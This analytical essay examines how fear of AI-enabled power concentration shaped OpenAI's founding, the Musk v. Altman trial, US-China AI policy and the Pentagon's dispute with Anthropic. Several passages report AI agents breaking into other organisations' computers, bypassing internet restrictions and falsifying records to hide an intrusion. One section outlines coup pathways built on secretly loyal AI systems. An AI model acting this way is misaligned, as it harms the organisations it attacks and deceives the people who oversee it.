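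Donations could not pay for OpenAI's plans. According to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024), OpenAI says the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, although its founders had announced $1 billion. By the summer of 2017, Musk, Brockman and Sutskever all thought OpenAI needed a for-profit company. Musk also mentioned China's new AI plan as a possible reason to change course, but he had discussed the change with Brockman eight days earlier.

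They disagreed about who should run the new company. Musk wanted to be chief executive and own more than half of it. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control," but that his share of the votes would quickly fall to about a quarter as the board grew.

On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever told him that this structure could leave him with absolute control over AGI. One of OpenAI's goals, they wrote, was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship." They shared Musk's worry that Hassabis might create one, and thought it would be a mistake to give Musk the same opportunity. (Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016* attributes the phrase to Musk, but it comes from this email.)

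Brockman and Sutskever described a commitment problem like the one in Fearon's model of war. They accepted that Musk might sincerely intend to give up control, but expected him to change his mind once the company was close to AGI. Musk had told them that their ability to leave would protect them. They answered that by then the company would matter more than any individual, so leaving would achieve little.

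They also distrusted Altman, and asked him in the same email whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. Musk replied within minutes that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. Altman wrote that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

In January 2018 Musk warned that OpenAI was on a path to "certain failure" relative to Google. He proposed greatly expanding OpenAI, AI work at his car company Tesla, or both. Brockman wrote in an email that he preferred to expand OpenAI, from about 40 people at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020. He also wrote that it would not matter who won if everyone died, and that OpenAI should not risk destroying the world in a close race. He wanted OpenAI to grow fast enough to compete with Google and still be willing to hold back at the end, but he did not explain in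 the email how it could do both.

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. That December, he estimated that OpenAI had a 0 percent chance of mattering compared with DeepMind and Google unless it changed dramatically. Four years later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Google had to catch up.

By then OpenAI had created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control, and Microsoft had invested $1 billion in it in 2019. OpenAI came to rely on Microsoft, one of the largest companies in the world, after refusing to be dependent on Musk.

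### Anthropic and xAI

In 2021 Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, founded Anthropic with several colleagues. They have mostly said they left because of disagreements about safety and doubts about how far they could trust OpenAI's leaders. They gave these reasons afterwards, which makes them weaker evidence of motive than the emails from 2015.

In March 2023, Musk started xAI and signed an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months. He may have sincerely wanted a pause and also wanted his own company in case nobody paused. But a pause would also have helped a newcomer catch up. At the trial in 2026, the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, remarked that Musk was building a company in exactly the same field despite the risks he described.

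OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were founded by people who distrusted whoever was ahead, and each became one more competitor for the others to worry about. In most versions of Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, adding a team makes every team less careful.

### Testimony in Musk v. Altman

In his lawsuit, Musk accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of breaking their promise to run a nonprofit for the public good. He testified in Oakland in late April 2026 that OpenAI existed because Google's co-founder Larry Page had called him a "specieist," meaning someone who favours humans over digital life. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* that OpenAI's lawyer attributed the lawsuit to "sour grapes" over a lost power struggle.

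Musk's story about Page concerns extinction, while his emails about DeepMind concern dictatorship. Musk described Page as not caring enough whether AI replaced humanity. Musk apparently feared both dangers, but only the fear of dictatorship is evidence that expecting concentrated power starts races.

ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial pitting Musk* (2026) reports Brockman's testimony that Musk insisted on being chief executive because "people needed to know he was in charge." Brockman was a defendant and had reason to portray Musk this way, but he and Sutskever had written almost the same thing to Musk in 2017, long before the lawsuit. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports Altman's claim that Musk wanted control of OpenAI to pass to his children, which is harder to check.

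Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, testified for Musk in his case against OpenAI, at $5,000 an hour. He told the court that whichever company developed AGI first would have a very big advantage and an increasing lead over everyone else, and that the winner-take-all struggle was itself a threat to humanity. eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* notes that he was there to describe the general pressure on AI companies and did not review OpenAI's documents in detail. His testimony therefore gives a general reason to race without showing what motivated the people in this case.

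Musk's testimony gives a reason to doubt that a lead would keep growing. He said xAI had "partly" trained its models on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If a company that starts seven years late can learn from the leader's products, being first may be worth less than Russell suggested. Russell's claim could still hold for a leader that kept its best system to itself and used it to build the next one.

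On 18 May the jury found unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted this advisory verdict and dismissed his claims, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The jurors answered only the questions about time limits, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026), so they did not decide who was telling the truth about 2017. Musk said he would appeal. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) describes an appeal already under way, but that is a separate one, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centres.

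### How much of this the fear explains

The founders wrote about the danger of Google winning before they founded OpenAI, so they did not invent this motive afterwards to justify themselves. However, Altman's first email was also a pitch to a very rich man, so he may have chosen the argument most likely to persuade him. Brockman and Sutskever admitted in 2017 that they had let the prospect of financial returns in two or three years drive their decisions. Sutskever's emails also show that he badly wanted to find out what larger computers could do.

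Money and ambition would probably have been enough to make these people build AI somewhere, but they explain less well why OpenAI began as a nonprofit. That structure made it harder to raise capital and, at least at first, ruled out a large fortune for its founders. Fear of concentrated power explains the choice better, although being a nonprofit also helped OpenAI recruit. Brockman and Sutskever's rejection of Musk's terms is stronger evidence of this fear, because it risked losing them their main donor. They also offered to give up their own shares and make themselves easy to fire if that would let them keep working with him.

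It is much less certain that their fear made AI progress faster overall. In 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google's main AI group had around 100,000 graphics processors, more than 150 times as many as OpenAI. Google and Facebook were already competing for researchers, and would have continued without OpenAI. But OpenAI pushed up salaries, and ChatGPT later made its rivals hurry. The fear had only a modest effect in 2015, but may have had a large one by 2023.

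### The pledges of 2026

In 2026 some of the same people called for restraint. AI company employees published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier," in July, and Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier," on 12 September. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (ANI, 2026) reports that he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators regardless of what its rivals did. Musk posted, "Dario is right," and Altman promised that OpenAI would make the same commitment as Anthropic.

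Mark Zuckerberg was less enthusiastic about an industry-wide slowdown. He implied it was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's own delay of a model, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). This fits his August essay, in which he wanted superintelligence to reach everyone. Someone who mainly fears monopoly may worry that a coordinated slowdown would protect the leading companies.

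The companies had begun to slow some of their work before Amodei's essay. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes pausing part of its training for two weeks in August and holding back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in some of its riskier training. Both companies had recently disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in late September after another agent got around its internet restrictions. OpenAI also shelved the release of a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

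These pauses are better evidence of restraint than the pledges because they slowed the companies down. But the companies were responding to AI systems they could not fully control, which would have been a reason to pause even if nobody had worried about a dictatorship. The pauses were also brief or partial, and Anthropic released a new flagship model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after Amodei's essay. By early October the companies had not agreed on a common pace.

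Fear that a rival would win still discouraged companies from restraint. In February 2026 Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company with this policy is least likely to stop when the race is close. Brockman had said in 2018 that OpenAI must be willing to stop in that situation.

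Fear of a dictatorship led Brockman and Sutskever to refuse to give Musk control of OpenAI in 2017. This limited one man's power, but they kept trying to build AGI as fast as they could.

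## What the United States and China have done so far

Countries, like companies, can race for profit alone, so to tell whether a government expects a permanent winner, we have to look for conduct that profit and ordinary rivalry would not produce. If American or Chinese leaders believed that the first country to reach superintelligence would win for good, they would probably put most of their country's computing power into one national project and keep their best models secret. They would also guard the laboratories like nuclear weapons plants, refuse to sell the rival anything useful, and plan how to stop the rival if it got ahead.

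Heavy spending on AI is poor evidence that either government expects AI to concentrate power, because hope of profit also explains it. Failure to act is only weak evidence against this, since worried governments can still be slow. Roosevelt received Einstein's warning in October 1939, but the US Army did not take over the atomic bomb project until 1942.

### Money, security and chips in the United States

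Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. American AI companies own their data centres, decide what to train in them, and expect customers to pay for the result. This differs from a war, in which the government tells factories what to make, although an opinion article, The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, calls such spending, together with export controls, a "wartime footing."

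Security is a better test, because a government that expected a permanent winner would not want its rival to steal the winning system. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) judged that security at the leading American laboratories was far too weak to stop a determined attack by a hostile state. It also warned that data centres contain Chinese parts that could conceal tools for spying or sabotage, and that moving these supply chains to America would take years. Some of the weakness would therefore remain even if the American government were very worried.

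Other gaps would be easy to close. In June 2026, American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) was still calling for federal minimum standards for the physical and cyber security of data centres. It estimated that by 2030 the country would need at least $500 billion more for AI computing than companies planned to spend, and $2 billion more for defences. If the US government believed its survival depended on these data centres, it would presumably have paid for the defences already.

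Of the two countries' actions so far, American export controls are the most consistent with a belief that AI will concentrate power. The Cairo Review describes an effort to slow Chinese companies' development of advanced models, which goes further than keeping weapons technology from the Chinese army. The controls cost American chipmakers sales, so profit doesn't explain them. Ordinary military rivalry might explain them, since better AI would help China's armed forces in a war even without superintelligence.

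The loosening of the controls is harder to reconcile with a fear of permanent defeat. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers and that the US government would take 25 percent of the proceeds. Officials might have believed that the chips were too few or too old to matter, or that China would otherwise build its own industry faster. But a government that feared permanent defeat would want to be very sure of this before allowing the sales.

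American policy has remained unsettled since. In September 2026, a newsletter from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, still listed whether to restrict China's access to advanced chips as an open question, alongside the regulation of Chinese open models (CNAS 2026). According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Trump has made clear that he does not want to share America's technological lead with China. He could still be willing to sell chips if he sees the lead mainly as a commercial advantage.

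### What Chinese plans ask for

China's State Council launched its AI+ Initiative in August 2025. Its targets are more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and new smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors pointed out that the initiative does not mention AGI. A government that expected the first superintelligence to decide the balance of power within a few years would have little reason to measure success by how many people and firms use today's AI.

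China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, mentions exploring paths towards developing AGI, according to Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026). This modest research aim shows that Chinese officials consider AGI possible enough to study, but it doesn't show that China is trying to get it first.

In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, examines whether and how far China is pursuing AGI. He considers four interpretations and doesn't choose between them, because he thinks Chinese policy is a messy and still-developing mix of all four. He concludes that AGI is becoming a higher priority in Beijing, but that it does not guide Chinese AI work as it guides Silicon Valley and may never do so. This leaves room for a laboratory to badly want AGI and a ministry to want better factories, without the leadership having had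 to choose between those goals.

Chinese companies' choices mostly fit the view that they are competing for something else. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes their direction to both the industry's constraints and Beijing's priorities. The Cipher Brief article describes companies with very different businesses. Zhipu AI earns more than 60 percent of its revenue by installing AI for other firms, while MiniMax earns about 70 percent by selling access to its models abroad. Alibaba gives away its Qwen models, downloaded more than 700 million times, to attract customers to its cloud computing services.

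Giving models away is very different from running a secret nuclear programme. However, a country that is behind has less to lose by publishing its models, since its rivals already have better ones. Openness may also win customers and attract researchers, which would help China catch up. If a Chinese company took a clear lead and kept publishing its best models, that would be much stronger evidence that Beijing does not expect a permanent winner.

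### Evidence that Beijing may be racing

Some Chinese companies and institutions name AGI as a long-term goal, according to Il Quotidiano del Sud's account of Stokes's report. They might reach it by a different route from American companies. China invests heavily in robotics and "embodied AI," meaning AI that acts in the physical world, and some researchers think this could produce systems with a better general understanding of the world. So Chinese developers may be trying to build AGI even though they haven't copied OpenAI's approach.

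Chinese military writers take AGI seriously too. *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*, posted on LessWrong, translates an article from the Chinese army's newspaper by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defense University, which trains China's most senior commanders. Hu was a major general and chief designer of the army's first large computer wargaming system, so the translator considers the article more than futurism. Hu's standing makes it likely that senior officers will read it. But armies also employ people like Hu to think about weapons that may never exist, and an article about how AGI would change war does not show that China has a programme to build it.

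A paper from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, observes that "no major power wants to fall behind" in AI. This is a weaker belief than expecting the winner to rule forever, but it can be enough to start a race. In Abraham and colleagues' model, a country may speed up simply because it expects its rival to do so. The Tsinghua paper instead argues that Chinese and American leaders should discuss AI safety, because dangers such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological research cross borders.

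On balance, the evidence suggests that Beijing wants to be strong in AI but is not yet organising the country around reaching AGI first. Chinese leaders could change their minds after a single breakthrough in China or the United States, so the evidence does not support a firm forecast.

American beliefs about China affect American policy whether or not they are right. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) writes that he often hears people concerned with AI safety argue that America must slow down but can't unless China does, and that China won't. He has met many people around the AI industry who say they are no experts on China, then defend American strategy based on what China will do. If they are wrong about China, they may be giving up a slower pace that both countries would have accepted.

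### Stokes's exercise

Stokes's report contains the clearest recent sign of preventive thinking close to the American government. He recommends that American policymakers hold an exercise to work out when and how they might intervene to prevent a Chinese AGI. He also wants the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. The options he discusses range from diplomacy and a faster American programme to spying, cyberattacks and, at the extreme, missile strikes on the data centres that train or run a Chinese AGI.

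Much of the press made what Stokes wrote sound like a call for bombing. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes a passage in which a "laggard state" could try to sabotage the leader's systems. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* presents the same passage as his recommendation for the United States. Stokes makes no prediction about whether AGI will arrive and only asks what would happen if it were imminent or already existed, but both articles say he considers it inevitable.

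Stokes calls physical attacks the most dangerous option and the one most likely to escalate. He writes that bombing would cross a threshold the two countries have never crossed. He also doubts it would work, since an AGI might run in many places or be easy to copy and move. After the South China Morning Post published a headline about military strikes, he wrote on X that analysing a strike is not the same as recommending one.

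That defence is fair, but the press did not invent the subject. According to 愛傳媒's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), an article from Taiwan, Stokes said at an online event on 3 September that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to judge whether extreme measures were necessary. This work could persuade officials that an attack would fail, as Robert Johnson's study of Chinese nuclear sites did in 1964. It could also give them a list of targets and a plan that looks usable in a crisis.

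He is less worried about cyber sabotage. Dir.bg's *Съветник на Обама*, a Bulgarian report, quotes his view that it might not provoke large-scale retaliation, because states already partly accept cyberattacks as normal conduct short of war. MAIM theorists expect something similar, and his view suggests that an American government would try hacking long before it considered missiles.

Yet Stokes argues that building AGI would not automatically let either country dominate the other. The country that built it would still have to turn the technology into growth, influence or military power at a reasonable cost, and it might not succeed. Kennedy likewise considered attacking China's nuclear programme without expecting China to conquer America. People can start to think about prevention when they expect a serious loss, even one well short of permanent subordination.

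The exercise would require finding out what China has. Stokes considers AI harder to monitor than a nuclear programme, because chips, data centres, electricity and skilled engineers all have civilian uses and do not prove that a secret project exists. He therefore also recommends a technical system for tracking what goes into AGI and how well the best models perform. If China pursued AGI through robotics, American analysts who mostly counted chips might miss the effort, or might mistake an ordinary robot factory for part of it.

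A think tank's advice is weak evidence of government intentions. Stokes felt he had to recommend the exercise, which suggests he knew of nobody who had done it properly. But Kennedy's discussions of attacking China stayed secret for decades, and a similar plan today might too.

### The reaction in China

Chinese commentators answered within days. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, published in the Communist Party-owned newspaper Global Times, called talk of force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism." It stressed that CNAS co-founder Kurt Campbell later worked in the White House, and suggested that such ideas could enter official policy. It also referred to a "preemptive strike", although the strikes Stokes discussed would be preventive.

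Hu Xijin, a former editor of the same newspaper, went further. According to the Taiwanese account, he argued that China should treat an attack on its data centres as a declaration of war and retaliate against American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific, and against the American mainland. He also wanted China to keep strengthening its nuclear forces. He presented this as deterrence and said he did not want a war. Stokes and Hu both presented their proposals as preparation for a danger from the other side, and each gave readers in the other country a reason to feel less safe. This is how a security dilemma works, though so far it involves only commentators.

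Other Chinese-language coverage was calmer or more scornful. In *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), 看看新闻 interviewed Peng Jiahao, an AI researcher in Shanghai, under a headline that attributed the talk of attacking Chinese data centers to America being rattled. *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), a commentary on 华侨网, a Chinese-language site in Canada, conceded that a think-tank report is not a government decision but said that publishing such ideas poisons the atmosphere.

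Xi Jinping still visited Washington three weeks after the episode and agreed to more talks on AI. China's nuclear build-up began years before Stokes wrote, so Hu's call for more weapons is not evidence that the report changed Chinese policy. The report's effect, if any, will more likely be on how Chinese officials interpret the next American cyberattack or military exercise.

### Iranian drones and Amazon's data centres

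On 1 March 2026, during the war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Gulf. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* reports that the strikes caused structural damage and interrupted power, and that the water used to put out fires caused further damage. Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guards had chosen the site in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

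Iran's attack on regional cloud computing sites targeted something its enemy was using at the time. Iran was already at war, and it did not claim to be stopping America from building superintelligence. Destroying a few of these sites would have been a poor way to do that, since American companies train many of their most advanced models elsewhere. The Allied raids on Norwegian heavy water in 1943 also took place during a war, but they were preventive.

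Besides its stated motive, Iran may have wanted to hurt an American company or frighten the Gulf states that host the company's buildings, but neither aim would make the attack preventive.

The strikes do offer evidence on whether a preventive attack could succeed. Hendrycks and colleagues worried about hypersonic missiles, but Iran did serious damage with drones. Brookings notes that data centres are expensive to hide and often easy to damage. A government planning to attack a rival's AI programme therefore has a recent example of the damage a fairly cheap weapon can do to a data centre, but none of what would follow such an attack on a nuclear power's territory, or of how long it would delay a programme spread over dozens of sites.

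### From the May summit to an incident channel

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. Before the September summit in Washington, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worked with Chinese officials on a channel for reporting incidents. On 25 September the White House announced an incident channel and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November. China's State Council confirmed both the next day.

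In the announcements quoted by *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the United States calls the new dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China calls it an "AI Dialogue". Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general because he dislikes the word "artificial". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said only that it attached importance to the American position and respected the wording. The American name is therefore almost no evidence that either leader expects machines far better than humans at nearly everything.

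The talks were also part of a wider attempt to improve relations. At the same summit, the two countries agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods, and they had already decided to extend their trade truce by two months. Leaders who wanted a successful summit had reason to include AI even if they were not very worried about it.

The White House gave no starting date for the channel and did not define which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). The analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then the two would need to agree on when to notify each other. He thought a likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country.

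During a test in July 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face and falsified records to hide it. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health data portal. If an American agent broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing would have to decide whether it was an accident or sabotage. A quick and honest explanation from Washington might prevent retaliation.

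The channel would be less useful if the two governments were already sabotaging each other's AI projects. A government that had ordered a covert cyberattack would have an incentive to call it an accident, and the other side would know this. Explanations would be easier to believe if each country could show records from its own companies, but those records might reveal secrets. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how the two countries protect sensitive information.

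Other experts who spoke to VOA expected the channel to deal with different emergencies. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson wanted both leaders to learn quickly of any incident affecting nuclear command systems. These uses address accidents and escaped AI systems, but they do little about the fear that one country will use a working superintelligence to dominate the other, because neither government has agreed to limit what it builds.

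Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most the two countries can agree on given their current relations. America is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. This belief makes China unwilling to accept limits that would preserve the American lead, but it may also make China less tempted to attack, since a country that expects to catch up has no need to.

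On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reported on a speech by Bessent. He said that the dialogue now existed and that the two countries were establishing the channel. He expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control. The report does not mention whether the exchange due that month had taken place.

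## Instability inside states

The expectation that AI will concentrate power could also destabilise a country from within. A faction might seize control of AI because it expects another faction to do so. Citizens and officials might resist their rulers while the rulers still need them. A government and an AI company might fight over control of the technology.

### Seizing power before a rival does

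Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Loyal AI systems could replace soldiers and civil servants who might refuse to obey. Someone could also build secret loyalties into AI systems that the army and government later rely on, or a few officials could keep the best systems to themselves and use them to plan, hack and design weapons. *AI-enabled coups* names leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters.

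This argument is about what AI can do, because none of these plots would work until the AI was capable enough. But expectation matters if a faction acts because it thinks a rival is about to act.

Suppose a faction values the constitution's survival at 10, ruling alone at 8, being ruled by a rival at 0, and a failed coup at −5. If its own coup has a 60 percent chance of success, attempting it is worth 0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 5 = 2.8. Doing nothing is worth 10(1 − q), where q is the chance that the rival seizes power. So the faction attempts a coup if it believes q is above 72 percent, even though it would prefer that nobody did. If AI raises the coup's chance of success to 90 percent, attempting it is worth 6.7, and the threshold for q falls to 33 percent.

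Better AI therefore makes a coup tempting even to a faction that is less afraid, and it probably increases the fear as well. But a real faction could also warn the public or go to court, which would often be safer than either choice in the example. The struggle for control of OpenAI in 2017 followed a similar logic, though nobody involved had military force.

### Officials who expect AI to replace them

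In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set out selectorate theory, which holds that a ruler's behavior depends on how many supporters he needs. A ruler who needs millions can't afford to bribe them all, so he has to provide things that benefit everyone, such as roads and fair courts. If he needs only a few hundred generals and officials, he can buy their support with money and jobs. If AI did the work of most of those officials, he would need even fewer people and have less reason to govern well for everyone else.

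The argument so far is also about AI capability. But officials who expect AI to end the ruler's dependence on them have a reason to remove him while he still needs them, and a ruler who suspects this has a reason to replace them quickly or in secret. The same could happen inside a company, where, as Stead and Hobbs point out, leaders depend on boards and senior executives much as rulers depend on generals.

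The officials might still do nothing. Suppose a ruler pays 1,000 supporters 1 unit each, and AI will soon let him manage with 100. If he spends the same total, he can pay each of the remaining 100 supporters 10 units. A supporter with a one in ten chance of keeping his place expects to get as much as before, and one who thinks himself indispensable expects to gain. The ruler can discourage a revolt by letting all 1,000 hope to keep their places. This would work much less well if they expected AI to replace them all.

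### Citizens who expect to lose their leverage

Ordinary citizens face a domestic version of the commitment problem, which the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson described in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000). When revolution threatened in nineteenth-century Europe, elites could promise to share more of their wealth, but could break the promise once the danger passed. Giving poorer people the vote was more convincing because it gave them lasting power.

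The promise alone may fail. In a simplified example, sharing is worth 1 a year to the poor, and a revolution would give them the equivalent of 0.4 a year after subtracting the damage. The elite shares only in years when the poor could revolt. If they could revolt every second year, the poor expect an average of 0.5 a year and do not revolt. If they could revolt only one year in ten, they expect 0.1, so they revolt when they get the chance unless the elite permanently gives up some power.

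Citizens who expect AI to make strikes and revolts useless are in an even worse position, because they may never get another chance to press their demands. This argument applies only to people who see the change coming, because others would have no reason to hurry. It also suggests that citizens should ask for more than the vote, since a ruler with an automated army could cancel elections.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) suggests that if citizens did lose their leverage, elites that no longer needed workers or soldiers would have an incentive to dismantle public education and no incentive to support a basic income for people who had lost their jobs. He considers this outcome unlikely but catastrophic. His argument is mostly about what AI could do, whether or not anyone expects it.

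Carvalho also gives a reason to doubt that people would resist in time. He cites a 2023 Pew Research Center report in which 62 percent of respondents expected AI to have a major impact on the workforce within twenty years, but only 28 percent expected an impact on their own job. He compares the danger to the fate of Japan's samurai, whose skill with swords was no match for conscripts with modern rifles. Some samurai rebelled in 1877, but by then the government had already abolished their stipends and created a conscript army, which defeated them.

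### The Pentagon's demands on Anthropic

The clearest fight so far between a government and an AI company over who controls the technology began in the United States in late 2025. Stead and Hobbs call it a "warning shot" about the dangers of concentrated power. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives the most detailed account in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which draws on emails between the two sides.

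American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but still would not let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare.

On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree and threatened to designate it a supply chain risk if it did not. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) describes this label as normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Hegseth also said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

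Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. In early March he formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

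The government did not behave as if Anthropic were an enemy. On 4 March Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In April the White House discussed working with the company on its new model, Mythos. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the military also used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

### Two courts disagree

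Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism of the government and had not given the company a chance to respond beforehand. The law in her case applies only if there is a risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The government did not dispute that Anthropic had no way to access, alter or shut down Claude once the Pentagon had it. But Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional authority, and the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

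On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this second law is broader because it covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motive. It also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not the company's public statements. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the majority's worry that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage."

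Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. By National Law Review's reading, the government could now treat a software supplier as a risk merely because it can cut off customers who don't pay.

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C.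 Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). On 20 November the Pentagon's ban still stood, and Michael said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk.

### What each side feared

Anthropic refused partly because it feared concentrated power. It argued in its emails that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In his January essay, Amodei had called for firm limits on how governments use AI, in order to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism." The company's main stated objection to autonomous weapons, however, was that it did not think Claude was reliable enough to decide whom to kill.

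The government also described the dispute as being about power. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations, and Trump wrote, "WE will decide the fate of our Country." These statements are weaker evidence of motive than the emails because both men were speaking to the public. Lin also thought they mainly wanted to make an example of a critic. The appeals court accepted the simpler explanation that the Pentagon wanted a product that would follow its instructions.

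Neither side had to believe in superintelligence to behave this way. A government can object to a supplier's conditions on any important weapon, and a company can worry about surveillance that uses existing AI. The dispute is good evidence that governments and AI companies will fight over control, but only modest evidence that they do so because they expect AI to lead to permanent domination.

It also shows that one company's refusal may achieve little. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent companies, so that no single developer can control those systems through a secret loyalty. But having several suppliers also makes it easier for a government to replace one that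 objects to its actions.

### Opposition to data centres, and attacks

Most public resistance to AI has had more local causes. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, counted $64 billion worth of American data centre projects that local opposition blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Residents complained mostly about electricity bills, water, noise and home values. In November 2025, voters in Georgia replaced two members of the commission that regulates the state's electricity prices. Rising bills dominated the campaign, and data centres were also an issue.

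Some people protesting against data centres may also resent the power of technology companies. But higher bills would be reason enough to object even if nobody expected AI to give anyone lasting control. Whatever the protesters' motives, the protests could limit such control because companies need data centres to train the largest models.

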